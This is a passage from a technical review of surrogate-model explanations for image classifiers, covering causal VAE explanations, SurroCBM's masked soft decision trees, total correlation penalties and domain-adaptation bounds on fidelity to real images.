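*I*(α;*Y*) has no simple formula for a neural decoder and classifier, so the method estimates it from generated images at every training step. For the 3s and 8s, it draws 100 settings of α and combines each with 25 random settings of β. The decoder turns these into 2,500 images, and the classifier returns class probabilities for each. Averaging the probabilities over the 25 images with the same α gives *p*(*y*|α), and averaging over all 2,500 gives *p*(*y*). The estimate is high if the average for each α strongly favors one class and the favored class varies with α.

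Training ran for 8,000 steps, which comes to 20 million classifier queries.

To increase the influence term, training computes how a change in each generated image would change the class probabilities and adjusts the decoder accordingly, while the classifier stays fixed. The method as published therefore needs the classifier's gradients as well as its outputs, and does not work with queries alone.

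### Digits and clothes

The classifier for 3s and 8s was 99.6% accurate. Changing the single α factor turned a 3 into an 8 or the reverse, while slant and stroke thickness stayed about the same. Changing the seven β factors altered properties such as slant and thickness but not the classifier's answer. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared the result with four methods that mark important pixels or patches, including LIME. Like the heat maps of birds, those methods cannot separate an 8's distinguishing loops from the thickness or slant of the same strokes.

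For a classifier of 1s, 4s and 9s, they used two α factors. Increasing one gradually closed the top of a 4 to make a 9, while the stem stayed in place.

They then explained a classifier that was 95.2% accurate at distinguishing t-shirts, dresses and coats in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The explanation used two α factors and four β factors. To test each factor, they encoded the validation images, replaced the factor with a random draw from its prior, decoded the result and measured the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell substantially when they randomised an α factor but barely changed when they randomised a β factor. They also reported the accuracy on images that the VAE had encoded and decoded without any replacement, which separates the effect of removing a factor from that of imperfect reconstruction.

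This test confirms that the separation between the two groups of factors holds on images not used in training. It is weaker evidence that the factors are good explanations, because the training objective already rewards α factors for changing the output. An α factor that altered sleeve length, neckline and brightness together could pass the test as easily as one that altered only sleeve length.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also relate the influence term to how well α alone could predict the classifier's output. With three classes, the output has at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The α factors for the clothing classifier carried about 1.49 bits of information about the output (1.03 in the natural-logarithm units they use), which leaves at most 0.10 bits of uncertainty. A standard inequality limits the error of the best possible guess to half the remaining uncertainty, or about 5%.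 They conclude that the factors can explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour, but "predict" would be more accurate than "explain". The bound also holds only for images that the decoder can produce.

When the decoder had 8 filters in each convolutional layer, changing the α factors still changed the classifier's answer and changing the β factors mostly did not, but the generated clothes bore little resemblance to the training images. With 64 filters, the generated images looked like the training data. A model that describes the data badly could therefore still appear to divide the factors correctly, so users should check the generated images before naming the factors.

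### The replication and its costs

The original code did not run when Verhoeven and colleagues began, so they rebuilt the models from the paper. They reproduced the main results and extended the test of randomising one factor at a time to both digit classifiers, where the α factors again mattered and the β factors did not. They used the original settings and also recorded training times:

| Classes | α factors | β factors | λ | Plain VAE | VAE with the influence term |
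|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.05 | 5 min 24 s | 34 min 25 s |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 5 min 17 s | 25 min 4 s |
| T-shirt, dress and coat | 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 3 min 58 s | 23 min 40 s |

The influence term made training roughly five to six times slower, mainly because of the 2,500 extra images at each step. Half an hour of training is manageable, but the images were tiny and grey and the classifiers were small. Verhoeven and colleagues doubt that the method, as implemented, would work beyond small data sets and simple classifiers.

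They also tried to explain a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. The VAE alone took more than five hours to train on the text, so they trained it without the influence term and added the term afterwards. The influence score never improved for more than three passes through the data, and the method failed to separate α from β. They suggest that known difficulties with training VAEs on text may be the cause, so it remains unclear whether the approach can work outside images.

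### Switches instead of sliding scales

Tran and colleagues want explanations of the form "this is class Y because it has A and B and does not have C". A continuous factor does not easily give such a sentence. A further problem appeared in their experiment on handwritten letters from A to F, where varying a single factor of the earlier method turned one D into a B and another D into a C. The first change adds a stroke across the middle and the second removes the right-hand side, so no single description covers both. The influence term allows this because it rewards changes in the classifier's output without requiring the visible change to be the same from image to image.

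A factor's visible change has to be consistent, but its effect on the answer can vary. In the equality task, changing the middle digit from 1 to 5 turns 115 into 155, which changes the answer from unequal to equal. The same change turns 111 into 151, which changes the answer from equal to unequal. A factor that did this would still have a clear name, and the classifier's rule would explain both outcomes.

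In Tran and colleagues' model, each concept has a binary switch indicating whether the image contains it. Each concept also has its own variants, which describe how it looks when present, and a set of global variants describes the image as a whole. For example, a concept that distinguishes E from F might have a switch for the bottom stroke and a variant for the stroke's length, while the slant of the whole letter would be a global variant. Because the switch is separate from the variants, lengthening the stroke and removing it are different operations, whereas a single continuous factor could represent both as changes along the same scale.

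Tran and colleagues also drop the assumption that concepts are independent. In block capitals from A to F, four of the six letters have a stroke across the middle (A, B, E and F), four have one along the bottom (B, C, D and E), and every letter has at least one of the two. If a model drew the two strokes independently at these rates, one image in nine would have neither and would match no letter. They therefore estimate the prior over switch settings, so that concepts can occur together more or less often than if they were independent.

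O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had named this as future work. They expected the sampling procedure to carry over easily, but thought it would be harder to learn factors that depend on one another. Correlated switches also bring back the problem of the two copied coin tosses, because a switch with no effect of its own can still carry information about the output if it tends to be on when a switch that has an effect is on. Finding a switch's effect requires flipping it while leaving the others unchanged.

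Tran and colleagues present the results of such flips as a transition graph. Its nodes are the classes, and its arrows show how images move between them when a concept is switched on or off. For the bottom stroke, an arrow labelled "off" would lead from E to F. The graph is easier to check than a score in bits, because a reader who knows the alphabet can see at once whether an arrow makes sense. Tran and colleagues also compute a total transition effect, which summarises how strongly a concept moves images between classes.

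Users can add their own preferences to the training as regularisers, extra penalty terms in the loss. For letters, one could penalise a switch that erases ink when it turns on, so that "on" always means something is present. Such a penalty makes the concepts easier to name, but it also steers them towards what the user expects to find, which may not be what the classifier relies on. Separate training runs can also discover different concepts for the same classifier, so a single run gives only one of several possible explanations, as with the trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted.

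### Scores without a surrogate predictor

Tran and colleagues, like O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, estimate the influence of latent factors by generating images and running the classifier on them. Neither method trains a surrogate predictor, a model that takes an image's factors and predicts the classifier's label. A transition graph can show that removing the bottom stroke tends to turn an E into an F, but it does not provide a rule for classifying a new image. Without a surrogate predictor, one also cannot measure fidelity the way Craven and Shavlik did for their trees.

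Both methods also explain one classifier at a time. A user would have to train four separate models for the four tasks on the three-digit images. The parity model's factor for the right digit might have no exact counterpart in the sum model, even though both classifiers need that digit.

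## The concept bottleneck surrogate and its training objective

SurroCBM has a surrogate predictor for each classifier, and all the predictors use the same set of latent factors. Pan and colleagues train the parts together, so both the images and the classifiers' outputs shape those factors.

### From image to answer

The encoder takes an 82-by-82-pixel image and returns six numbers, the values of the latent factors *z*₀ to *z*₅. Without the encoder, the trees would have to split on 6,724 pixels, none of which means much on its own.

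The explanation mask *m* has a row for each factor and a column for each task, which makes 24 entries here. For a given task, the surrogate multiplies each factor by its entry in that task's column. A factor with entry 0 becomes 0 for every image, so the tree cannot use it to tell images apart. Without the mask, every tree would receive all six factors, and the parity tree might use slant if slanted numbers happened to be odd more often in the training data.

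Each task has its own soft decision tree, which takes the masked factors and returns a probability for each class. Concept bottleneck models often use a linear predictor here, as Knab and colleagues note, but a linear predictor would fail on the equality task. If one factor represents D2 and another D3, the nine pairs of digits can be plotted as points in a plane. The three equal pairs have the same average position as the six unequal ones, so no straight line can separate the two groups.

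The decoder takes all six factors, unmasked, and returns an image. The trees don't use the decoder, but without it the encoder could discard everything that doesn't affect the four classifiers, and nobody could see how a factor changes the image. Pan and colleagues also want the factors to explain classifiers added later. For each new classifier, they freeze everything trained so far and fit only a new mask column and a new tree. This can work only if the factors already contain the information the new classifier uses.

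### Soft decision trees

An ordinary decision tree sends each input either left or right. A slight change to a threshold usually alters no decision at all, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, instead give each node *i* a probability of sending the input right:

$$p_i(z) = \sigma\big(\beta(w_i \cdot z + b_i)\big)$$

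Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharp the decision is. Training determines the weights *w*ᵢ and the offset *b*ᵢ. The input *z* is an image's pixels in Frosst and Hinton's trees and the masked factors in SurroCBM. Each leaf ℓ holds a distribution *Q*^ℓ over the classes, which is the same for every input. The probability *P*^ℓ of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it.

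Frosst and Hinton fix the size of the tree first and then adjust all nodes and leaves at once, whereas standard algorithms choose one split at a time. The loss compares every leaf with the target probabilities *T*, weighted by the chance of reaching that leaf:

$$L(z) = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(z) \sum_k T_k \log Q^{\ell}_k$$

(This follows their description in words. The formula they print takes a further logarithm, of a number that is never positive.)

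Some nodes got stuck during training because they sent almost every input down the same branch, which put them on the flat part of the logistic curve, where the gradient nearly vanishes. Frosst and Hinton therefore penalise nodes that use their two branches unevenly. The penalty halves with each level down the tree, since an uneven split may be appropriate near the bottom.

A tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy on handwritten digits when trained on the true labels. It reached 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the labels and a neural network's predictions, about halfway to the network's 99.21%.

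Such a tree can answer with the average of all its leaves or with only the most probable leaf. The average was marginally more accurate, but explaining it involves every node. Frosst and Hinton use the most probable leaf, whose explanation involves only the nodes on one path. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, points out that this makes single answers easier to follow but leaves the whole tree as hard to read as before. Marton also considers the splits harder to read than an ordinary tree's, because each weighs many inputs together.

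The mask reduces this second problem. If it keeps one factor, every split is a threshold on that factor, and if it keeps two, every split is a line one can draw.

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses a robot's next action using a tree without slanted splits. Each node tests a single named concept, such as whether an object is inside a container. The system can use an ordinary tree because a vision-language model labels the concepts, which fixes their values before the tree is fitted. Pan and colleagues have no concept labels, so agreement with the classifiers has to help determine what the factors represent. The training signal must therefore pass back through the tree to the encoder.

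### An image of 155 in the equality task

In Pan and colleagues' trained model, *z*₁ represents D3 and *z*₅ represents D2. Raising *z*₁ changes the right digit from 0 to 5 and then to 1. The numbers below are invented, with both factors near −1.5 for a 0, near 0 for a 5 and near 1.5 for a 1, and without the encoder's random noise.

1. The encoder turns the image into (−0.4, 0.1, 1.2, 0.7, −0.9, 0.2).
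2. The equality column of the mask is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), which leaves *z*₁ = 0.1 and *z*₅ = 0.2.
3. The top node sends the image right with probability σ(4(*z*₅ − *z*₁ + 0.75)) = σ(3.4) ≈ 0.97. To the left is a leaf that gives "equal" a probability of 2%.
4. The second node sends it right with probability σ(4(*z*₁ − *z*₅ + 0.75)) = σ(2.6) ≈ 0.93. The right-hand leaf gives "equal" 98%, and the left-hand leaf gives it 2%.
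5. The image reaches the 98% leaf with probability 0.97 × 0.93 ≈ 0.90. Averaging all three leaves gives "equal" about 88.5%.
6. The decoder turns the six original values back into an image, which the loss compares with the input.

The path amounts to a rule that the two factors must differ by less than 0.75. For an image of 151, *z*₁ would be near 1.5, and the top node would send the image left with a probability of about 90%. Two slanted splits are enough here, whereas an ordinary tree that tests one factor at a time would need six.

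Suppose the classifier outputs "equal" and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate assigns to that output, so the loss is −ln 0.885 ≈ 0.12. Gradient descent can reduce it by adjusting the tree, or by changing the encoder so that *z*₁ and *z*₅ lie closer together when the digits match. The classifier's output is a fixed target, like a label, so the gradient does not have to pass through the classifier, whereas in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method it does.

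### The three losses and their weights

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_I + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_F + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_E$$

The identifiability loss 𝓛_I is the VAE objective. The fidelity loss 𝓛_F is a distance between the surrogate's output and the classifier's. The explainability loss has three parts of its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_E = D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \lambda_3 \sum_{j,k} m_{jk}^2 + \lambda_4\, C(\gamma)$$

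The three penalties are the total correlation of the factors, the sum of the squared mask entries, and a measure *C* of how complex the trees are, where γ denotes the trees' parameters. The coefficient λ₂ multiplies all three, so raising it strengthens them together.

| Term | What makes it large | Weight | Risk if the weight is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Poor reconstructions, or codes far from the prior | 1 | Factors that describe handwriting better than they predict answers |
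| Fidelity | Answers that differ from the classifier's | λ₁ | Factors that predict answers but have no clear visible meaning |
| Total correlation | Factors that depend on one another | λ₂ | Distorted factors where real properties go together |
| Mask sparsity | Many factors per task | λ₂λ₃ | Trees without a factor they need |
| Tree complexity | Large trees | λ₂λ₄ | Trees too simple to copy the classifier |

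Pan and colleagues do not report the values they used.

Pan and colleagues use "identifiability" in the name of the first loss to mean that one can recover the image from its factors. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in its usual, stronger theoretical sense, in which the data determine the factors themselves, except for their order and scale. The VAE objective alone does not provide identifiability in this stronger sense.

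The formula for this loss also has the wrong sign. As printed, Pan and colleagues minimise a sum that includes the bound a VAE maximises. This would reward bad reconstructions, so it is almost certainly a misprint. *Multi-objective Deep Data Generation with Correlated Property Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier generative model that Bo Pan and Liang Zhao worked on before SurroCBM, and the corresponding terms there have the right sign.

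Pan and colleagues don't say how they train the mask, but the same earlier paper may explain it. Gradient descent changes values in small steps, so it can't directly train entries that must be 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues use a similar mask to link latent factors to properties of the data, and train it with a technique called Gumbel-softmax. Each entry has a learned probability of being 1, and during training a smooth approximation replaces the random draw, giving values between 0 and 1.

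If SurroCBM does the same, its choice of penalty matters. When every entry is zero or one, the sum of squares counts the ones. When entries can take values in between, lowering one from 0.1 to 0 reduces the penalty by only 0.01, compared with 0.1 under the absolute-value penalty that Wang and colleagues use. An entry of 0.1 also hides very little of the factor, because the tree can undo the scaling by multiplying by ten. Lachapelle and colleagues discuss a similar problem in their model, where shrinking the predictor's weights and enlarging the features leaves the output unchanged, and suggest normalising the features to prevent it.

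Pan and colleagues don't define the complexity measure *C* either. Marton describes a tree's complexity by its depth and its number of nodes, but both are whole numbers, so they give no gradient. The learned equality tree has eight decision nodes in four layers, while a full tree with four layers would have 15. Some step presumably removes nodes, but the paper doesn't describe it.

### Total correlation

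In the formula above, *q(z)* is the distribution of codes over the whole data set, which is the average of the encoder's distributions for all images. Each *q(zⱼ)* is the distribution of one factor on its own. If the factors are independent, the product of these single-factor distributions equals *q(z)*, and the total correlation is zero. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) credits the measure to Watanabe (1960) and adds it to the VAE's loss as a penalty.

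Checking the factors two at a time can miss dependence among three or more. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three binary factors and four equally likely combinations: 001, 010, 100 and 111. Any two factors are independent, yet together they determine the third. The factors' individual entropies sum to 3 bits, but their joint entropy is 2 bits, so their total correlation is 1 bit.

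For this penalty Pan and colleagues follow Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), who showed in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* that an ordinary VAE already contains it. Averaged over the data, the VAE's divergence from the prior splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(z;x) + D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

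The first part is the information the code carries about the image, the second is the total correlation, and the third is the distance of each factor from its prior. SurroCBM therefore counts total correlation twice, with a combined weight of 1 + λ₂. The older β-VAE raises the weight on all three parts, which also penalises information the decoder needs. Chen and colleagues found, on images of simple shapes and synthetic faces, that raising only the weight on total correlation gave a better balance between separating the factors and modelling the images well.

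Total correlation is hard to compute because *q(z)* depends on every image in the data set, while each training step uses only a small batch. A code usually has almost no density under the distributions the encoder gives other images, so averaging over a random batch tends to underestimate *q(z)*. Chen and colleagues always include the image that the code came from and weight the average to compensate. Their estimate is still biased, and Li and colleagues criticise such batch estimates for their high variance.

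Requiring independent factors is reasonable for the three-digit images, where each digit varies independently of the others if all 27 numbers are equally common. The requirement fits other data less well, which is why Tran and colleagues dropped it. Wang and colleagues mention the width of a face and the size of its eyes, which tend to vary together. A penalty on total correlation discourages separate factors for such properties.

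### Why several classifiers help

If the surrogate recovers the three digits, the mask should look like this:

| Factor | Left-digit | Parity | Equality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A row with several 1s represents a concept that tasks share, and a row with a single 1 would represent a concept that only one task needs. A row of 0s represents a property, such as slant, that helps to rebuild the image but is not used in any answer.

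Fitting the classifiers together also affects which factors the surrogate learns. With the equality task alone, the surrogate could replace the factors for D2 and D3 with two mixtures of them, and the mask would still need two ones. Parity depends only on D3, so with mixed factors the parity column of the mask would need two ones instead of one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a separate factor for D3.

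Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if many tasks share a set of features and each task's predictor uses as few of them as possible, the learned features match the true ones up to order and scale. One condition is that, for every feature, the tasks that don't use it must together use all the others. The running example meets this condition for D1 and D2 but not for D3, because the only task that doesn't use D3, the left-digit task, doesn't use D2 either. A factor for D2 could therefore include part of D3 without adding any 1s to the mask, because both tasks that use D2 also receive D3 and can undo the mixture. Adding a fifth classifier for whether D1 equals D2 would meet the condition. The theorem assumes linear predictors and infinitely many tasks, so it is only a guide to what SurroCBM's trees will do.

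The total correlation penalty discourages mixing D2 with D3 in one factor, even where the tasks do not, because that factor would depend on the factor for D3. But the penalties can also conflict. Suppose one of the three spare factors represented whether D2 and D3 match. The equality task would then need one factor instead of two, and a simpler tree. Total correlation would rise by 0.92 bits, because D2 and D3 fully determine the new factor, and the decoder would have one fewer factor for the handwriting. With a large enough λ₃, this shortcut would still lower the overall loss, even though the new factor only duplicates the classifier's answer.

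### Named concepts and likelihood ratios

*Towards Black-Box Explainability with Gaussian Discriminant Knowledge Distillation* (Haselhoff, Kronenberger et al., 2021) also trains a surrogate that works through concepts, but uses concepts chosen in advance. The black box is a network that detects people in photographs, and the concepts are torso, hand, foot, leg, arm and head. A separate network, trained on 107,864 labelled image crops, gives each concept a score *z*ⱼ for how clearly it is present.

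The surrogate describes each concept's scores with two bell curves, one for crops that show a person (*y* = 1) and one for crops that don't (*y* = 0). It treats the concepts as independent within each class, so the log-odds of "person" are a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(y=1\mid z)}{p(y=0\mid z)} = \sum_j \log\frac{p(z_j\mid y=1)}{p(z_j\mid y=0)} + \log\frac{p(y=1)}{p(y=0)}$$

Each term in the first sum is one concept's contribution to the answer, positive if it supports "person" and negative if it counts against it. These contributions are easier to read than a path through a tree, and the concepts have names from the start.

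So far, this model uses no information about the detector. A second network takes the image as input and shifts the bell curves to bring the surrogate's confidence closer to the detector's, while a penalty keeps the curves close to their original positions. For one image of a partly hidden person, the detector's confidence was 0.00, while the surrogate's was 0.54 with the original curves and 0.03 with the shifted ones. Across the test data, shifting the curves raised the correlation between the two confidences from 0.69 to 0.81.

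The shifts weaken the explanation because the second network receives the whole image and can use information missing from the six scores. Haselhoff and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, the surrogate could match the detector while ignoring the concepts entirely. SurroCBM's trees receive only the factors and apply the same splits to every image.

Adding up separate contributions would also fail on the equality task, because neither D2 nor D3 alone is informative about the answer. With fixed curves, both contributions would be zero for every image, whereas a tree can compare the two digits.

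*The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a later model that is closer to SurroCBM in design. It replaces the named concepts with learned latent factors and adds a decoder. But its Gaussian classifier makes the predictions itself, so the model explains its own predictions and cannot be applied to an existing classifier.

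## Training the surrogate on samples it generates itself

Pan and colleagues first train SurroCBM on the original data set, then continue training it on images that its own decoder generates and the classifier labels. They add these images because an outsider usually lacks the classifier's training data, and a small set of other images may not show how the classifier behaves in general.

### The algorithm

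The second phase deals with one classifier at a time. For the parity classifier, the ideal mask keeps only the factor for the right digit, *z*₁. Using the invented values from the example of 155, where a *z*₁ near 0 stands for a 5, the steps are:

1. Draw a value for each related factor, meaning each factor to which the mask gives a one. For parity this is only *z*₁, and the draw might be 0.1.
2. Draw values for the five unrelated factors from the prior.
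3. Put the six values in order and decode them. The result might be the number 015 in slanted handwriting.
4. Submit the image to the classifier, which answers "odd".
5. Compute the full loss, as for an image from the data set. The encoder turns the image back into six factors, the tree predicts the parity from *z*₁, and the decoder rebuilds the image.
6. Adjust the encoder, decoder, mask and tree to reduce the loss.
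7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with the same *z*₁ until there have been *n*ᵁ draws of the unrelated factors. Then return to step 1, for *n*ᴿ draws of the related factors in all.

As a formula, with *z*ᴿ for the related factors, *z*ᵁ for the unrelated ones and *g* for the decoder, the second phase minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z^R)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(z^U)}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(z^R \oplus z^U)\big)$$

where ⊕ means putting the two groups back in their original order. The distribution *p*(*z*ᴿ) is up to the user. Someone interested in the border between even and odd could draw *z*₁ mostly from values between those for a 0 and a 5.

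The second phase uses *n*ᴿ × *n*ᵁ queries per task. Pan and colleagues don't report either number. With 100 and 25 draws, the numbers O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used at every training step, the phase would take 2,500 queries per task, or 10,000 for all four. If the full loss includes the fidelity terms of the other three tasks, every image also needs a query to each of their classifiers, which quadruples the count.

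The published algorithm updates after every image. This can't work exactly as written, because total correlation has to be computed over many codes together. Pan and colleagues presumably process the images in batches.

### Why vary factors that should not matter

Drawing many values for the unrelated factors tests two parts of the surrogate, even though these factors should have no effect on the classifier's answer.

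One is the encoder. All 25 images with the same *z*₁ should show the same right digit, with different left digits and handwriting. If the encoder's estimate of *z*₁ shifts when the left digit changes, some of the images will land on the wrong side of a split in the tree. The tree's prediction then varies while the classifier's stays the same, which raises the fidelity loss. The original data rarely contains two images that have exactly the same right digit but differ in everything else.

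Training on generated samples can also help correct the mask. Suppose the first phase wrongly removed D2 from the equality task. Among generated images with a 5 on the right, the classifier would label about a third "equal", depending on a digit that the tree cannot use. The best the tree could do is to give "equal" a probability of one third every time, for an average loss of about 0.64. Restoring D2 could reduce the loss almost to zero, so training would favour changing the mask entry. The same mistake would also increase the loss on the original images, but a small data set might contain few examples that reveal it.

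### Results on the three-digit images

Pan and colleagues report one score per task without the second phase and one with it. The table adds the best constant guess, assuming 27 equally common numbers, and the relative fall in the error rate:

| Task | Best constant guess | Without generated images | With generated images | Cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-digit | 33% | 93.61% | 95.96% | 37% |
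| Parity | 67% | 93.93% | 95.32% | 23% |
| Equality | 67% | 88.23% | 94.47% | 53% |
| Sum | 22% | 51.61% | 73.20% | 45% |

The raw scores understate how much the surrogate improved on the equality task, because a constant guess leaves only 33 points to gain on either parity or equality. Over the second phase, the share of those points that the surrogate gained rose from 82% to 86% for parity and from 65% to 83% for equality.

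Even with generated images, the surrogate gets more than a quarter of the sums wrong. Pan and colleagues attribute the low score to the use of ten classes, but the tree probably also contributes. If the encoder captured each digit correctly 95% of the time, all three would be correct in about 86% of images, and a tree that added them correctly would score about the same. But along *z*₁ the right-hand digit changes from 0 to 5 to 1, so the sum rises and then falls, which is hard for a small tree to fit.

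The gain was larger when the surrogate had fewer original images to learn from. This fits Bastani and colleagues' experiment with 97 patient records, where invented inputs also helped most.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Pan and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs or the size of the test set. With 1,000 test images, the choice of images alone would give each parity score a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the parity gain of 1.39 points could be partly chance. The gains on equality and the sum are too large to explain this way. Pan and colleagues also do not describe a control surrogate trained for just as long on the original images, so extra training may account for some of the improvement. The column headings refer to accuracy without specifying whether it is measured against the classifier's answers or the correct ones. The difference is small if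 the four classifiers rarely err, but the paper does not report their accuracy.

The constant guesses are based on 27 different numbers, although Pan and colleagues state that there are nine. They also describe the sum as a ten-class task, which supports 27 because nine numbers can have at most nine different sums.

### When the gain carries over to real images

In the second phase, the surrogate generates the images and the classifier labels them, so this phase can't reveal the classifier's reliance on anything the decoder leaves out, such as a small mark in the corner of the picture.

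The decoder can also generate images with no real counterpart, because the penalty on divergence from the prior usually leaves some empty regions between the codes. *CoVAE* (2025) calls this the "prior hole" problem of VAEs. The classifier labels these images like any others, and the tree may use splits to fit them.

A result from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one kind of data and used on another, limits how much these mismatches can matter. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for tasks with two classes, such as parity and equality. Take a family of possible surrogates and let ε(*h*) be the share of images on which surrogate *h* disagrees with the classifier. Then, leaving out a term for sampling error,

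$$\varepsilon_{\text{real}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{generated}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

The divergence *d* measures how differently the surrogates in the family behave on real and generated images. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of surrogates, between how often the two disagree on real images and how often they disagree on generated ones. The residual λ is the lowest sum of error rates on real and generated images that any single surrogate in the family can reach.

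The proof takes three steps. Let *h*\* be the surrogate that reaches λ.

1. On real images, *h* disagrees with the classifier at most as often as *h*\* does, plus the share of images on which *h* and *h*\* disagree with each other.
2. That share is at most *d*/2 higher on real images than on generated ones.
3. On generated images, *h* and *h*\* disagree at most as often as *h* and the classifier do, plus *h*\* and the classifier.

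Adding these up gives the bound, with the two error rates of *h*\* combined in λ.

Ben-David and colleagues estimate *d* by training a discriminator to tell the two kinds of data apart. If its error rate is *e*, the estimate is 2(1 − 2*e*). Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the parity classifier on 4% of generated images. If the discriminator is wrong 45% of the time, barely better than guessing, *d* is about 0.2, and the surrogate's error on real images is at most 14% plus λ. If the discriminator is wrong only 10% of the time, the limit is 84% plus λ, which guarantees almost nothing. The estimate also tends to be too low, because the theorem requires a more demanding comparison than a single discriminator provides.

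A network given the pixels could probably tell most VAE images from real ones, but once the encoder is fixed, the trees take only its factors as input. Blur therefore increases *d* only if it changes the distribution of those factors. One could train the discriminator on the codes of real and generated images instead.

Schmalwasser and colleagues apply the same bound to concept bottlenecks that learn their concepts from a separate data set. They treat λ as negligible because a concept such as "yellow belly" has the same definition in both data sets, so a single rule can be right for both. In SurroCBM, the same classifier labels both the real and the generated images. But λ is small only if some surrogate in the family can copy that classifier, and a small tree on a few factors may not be able to. Suppose the mark in the corner appears in 1% of real images and always reverses the classifier's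 answer, but the encoder and decoder both ignore it. The surrogate could then agree with the classifier on every generated image, and *d* could be zero, but the surrogate would still be wrong on 1% of real images. This error is part of λ and can be detected only by querying the classifier on real images.

Anyone who has real images can easily make such queries. The surrogate's fidelity on held-out real images is more informative than the bound. Pan and colleagues' scores presumably come from such images. If so, the gain did carry over to images like those in TripleMNIST.

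The theory also helps explain why the gain is larger when data are scarce. Ben-David and colleagues study how to weight a small sample of the target data against a larger sample of similar data. They find that the similar data stop helping once the target sample exceeds roughly *C*/*A*², where *C* measures the complexity of the family of models and *A* is the mismatch *d*/2 + λ plus an allowance for sampling error. With their illustrative values of *C* = 1,601 and *A* = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 examples. Beyond it, even unlimited similar data would make the bound worse. Halving *A* would raise the threshold to about 12,500. By the same reasoning, a decoder that draws more realistic images should remain useful for larger data sets.

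### Recovering the factors behind a generated image

The factor values that produced a generated image are known, unlike those of a real image, but the training loss does not use them. The encoder estimates the factors from the image, and no term in the loss compares these estimates with the original values.

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* that the encoder of an ordinary VAE often fails to recover the latent codes from which its own decoder generated images. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded an image of a coloured digit, it gradually changed. This happens because training constrains the encoder only on the images in the data set, so even a perfect score on those images leaves its behaviour on others undetermined.

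The remedy adds generated images to the training, with a term that rewards the encoder for returning a code close to the one that produced each image. This raised the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the codes to identify the digit from 93.8% to 97.3%. When an attacker could alter each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 88.1%. This robustness matters for explanations because a factor value that jumps after an invisible change to the image is a poor basis for explaining the answer.

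*Embrace the Gap* (2022) gives a more favourable result for ordinary VAEs. As the assumed noise in the decoder's output shrinks towards zero, the best possible encoder approaches the decoder's inverse. Pan and colleagues don't report the noise level they assume, and a trained encoder may be far from the best possible one.

SurroCBM penalises some encoder errors indirectly, because it must also reconstruct the generated images and a wrong code usually decodes to a different picture. The fidelity loss catches these errors less reliably. Suppose the method draws *z*₁ = 1.5, which stands for a 1, and the encoder returns 0.3, which stands for a 5. Both digits are odd, so the parity tree still gives the right answer. Adding the squared difference between the drawn and recovered factors to the loss would penalise this mistake directly, without further queries.

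### Updating the decoder

In step 6, the algorithm also adjusts the decoder, which creates a difficulty that Pan and colleagues do not discuss. Changing the decoder changes the generated image *x*, and this affects both answers that the fidelity loss compares, the surrogate's *f*′(*x*) and the classifier's *f*(*x*). With 𝒟 for the distance between the answers, the gradient for the decoder's weights θ is

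$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_F}{\partial \theta} = \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{D}}{\partial f'}\,\frac{\partial f'}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{D}}{\partial f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor ∂*f*/∂*x* is the gradient of the classifier, which someone who can only submit queries does not have.

One could drop that part of the gradient and treat the classifier's answer as a constant. The remaining gradient would push the decoder towards images for which the surrogate already gives that answer. Micaelli and Storkey do the reverse, training a generator to find images on which the two models disagree.

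The problem would remain even if the classifier's gradient were supplied, because the decoder would still control the data used to compute the loss. If it produced the same grey image for every code, the reconstruction would be perfect, the classifier would always give the same output, and a tree with a single leaf could match it. The encoder could return the prior for every image, and the mask could be all zeros. Every term of the loss would then be at its minimum, even though the surrogate would explain nothing about the classifier.

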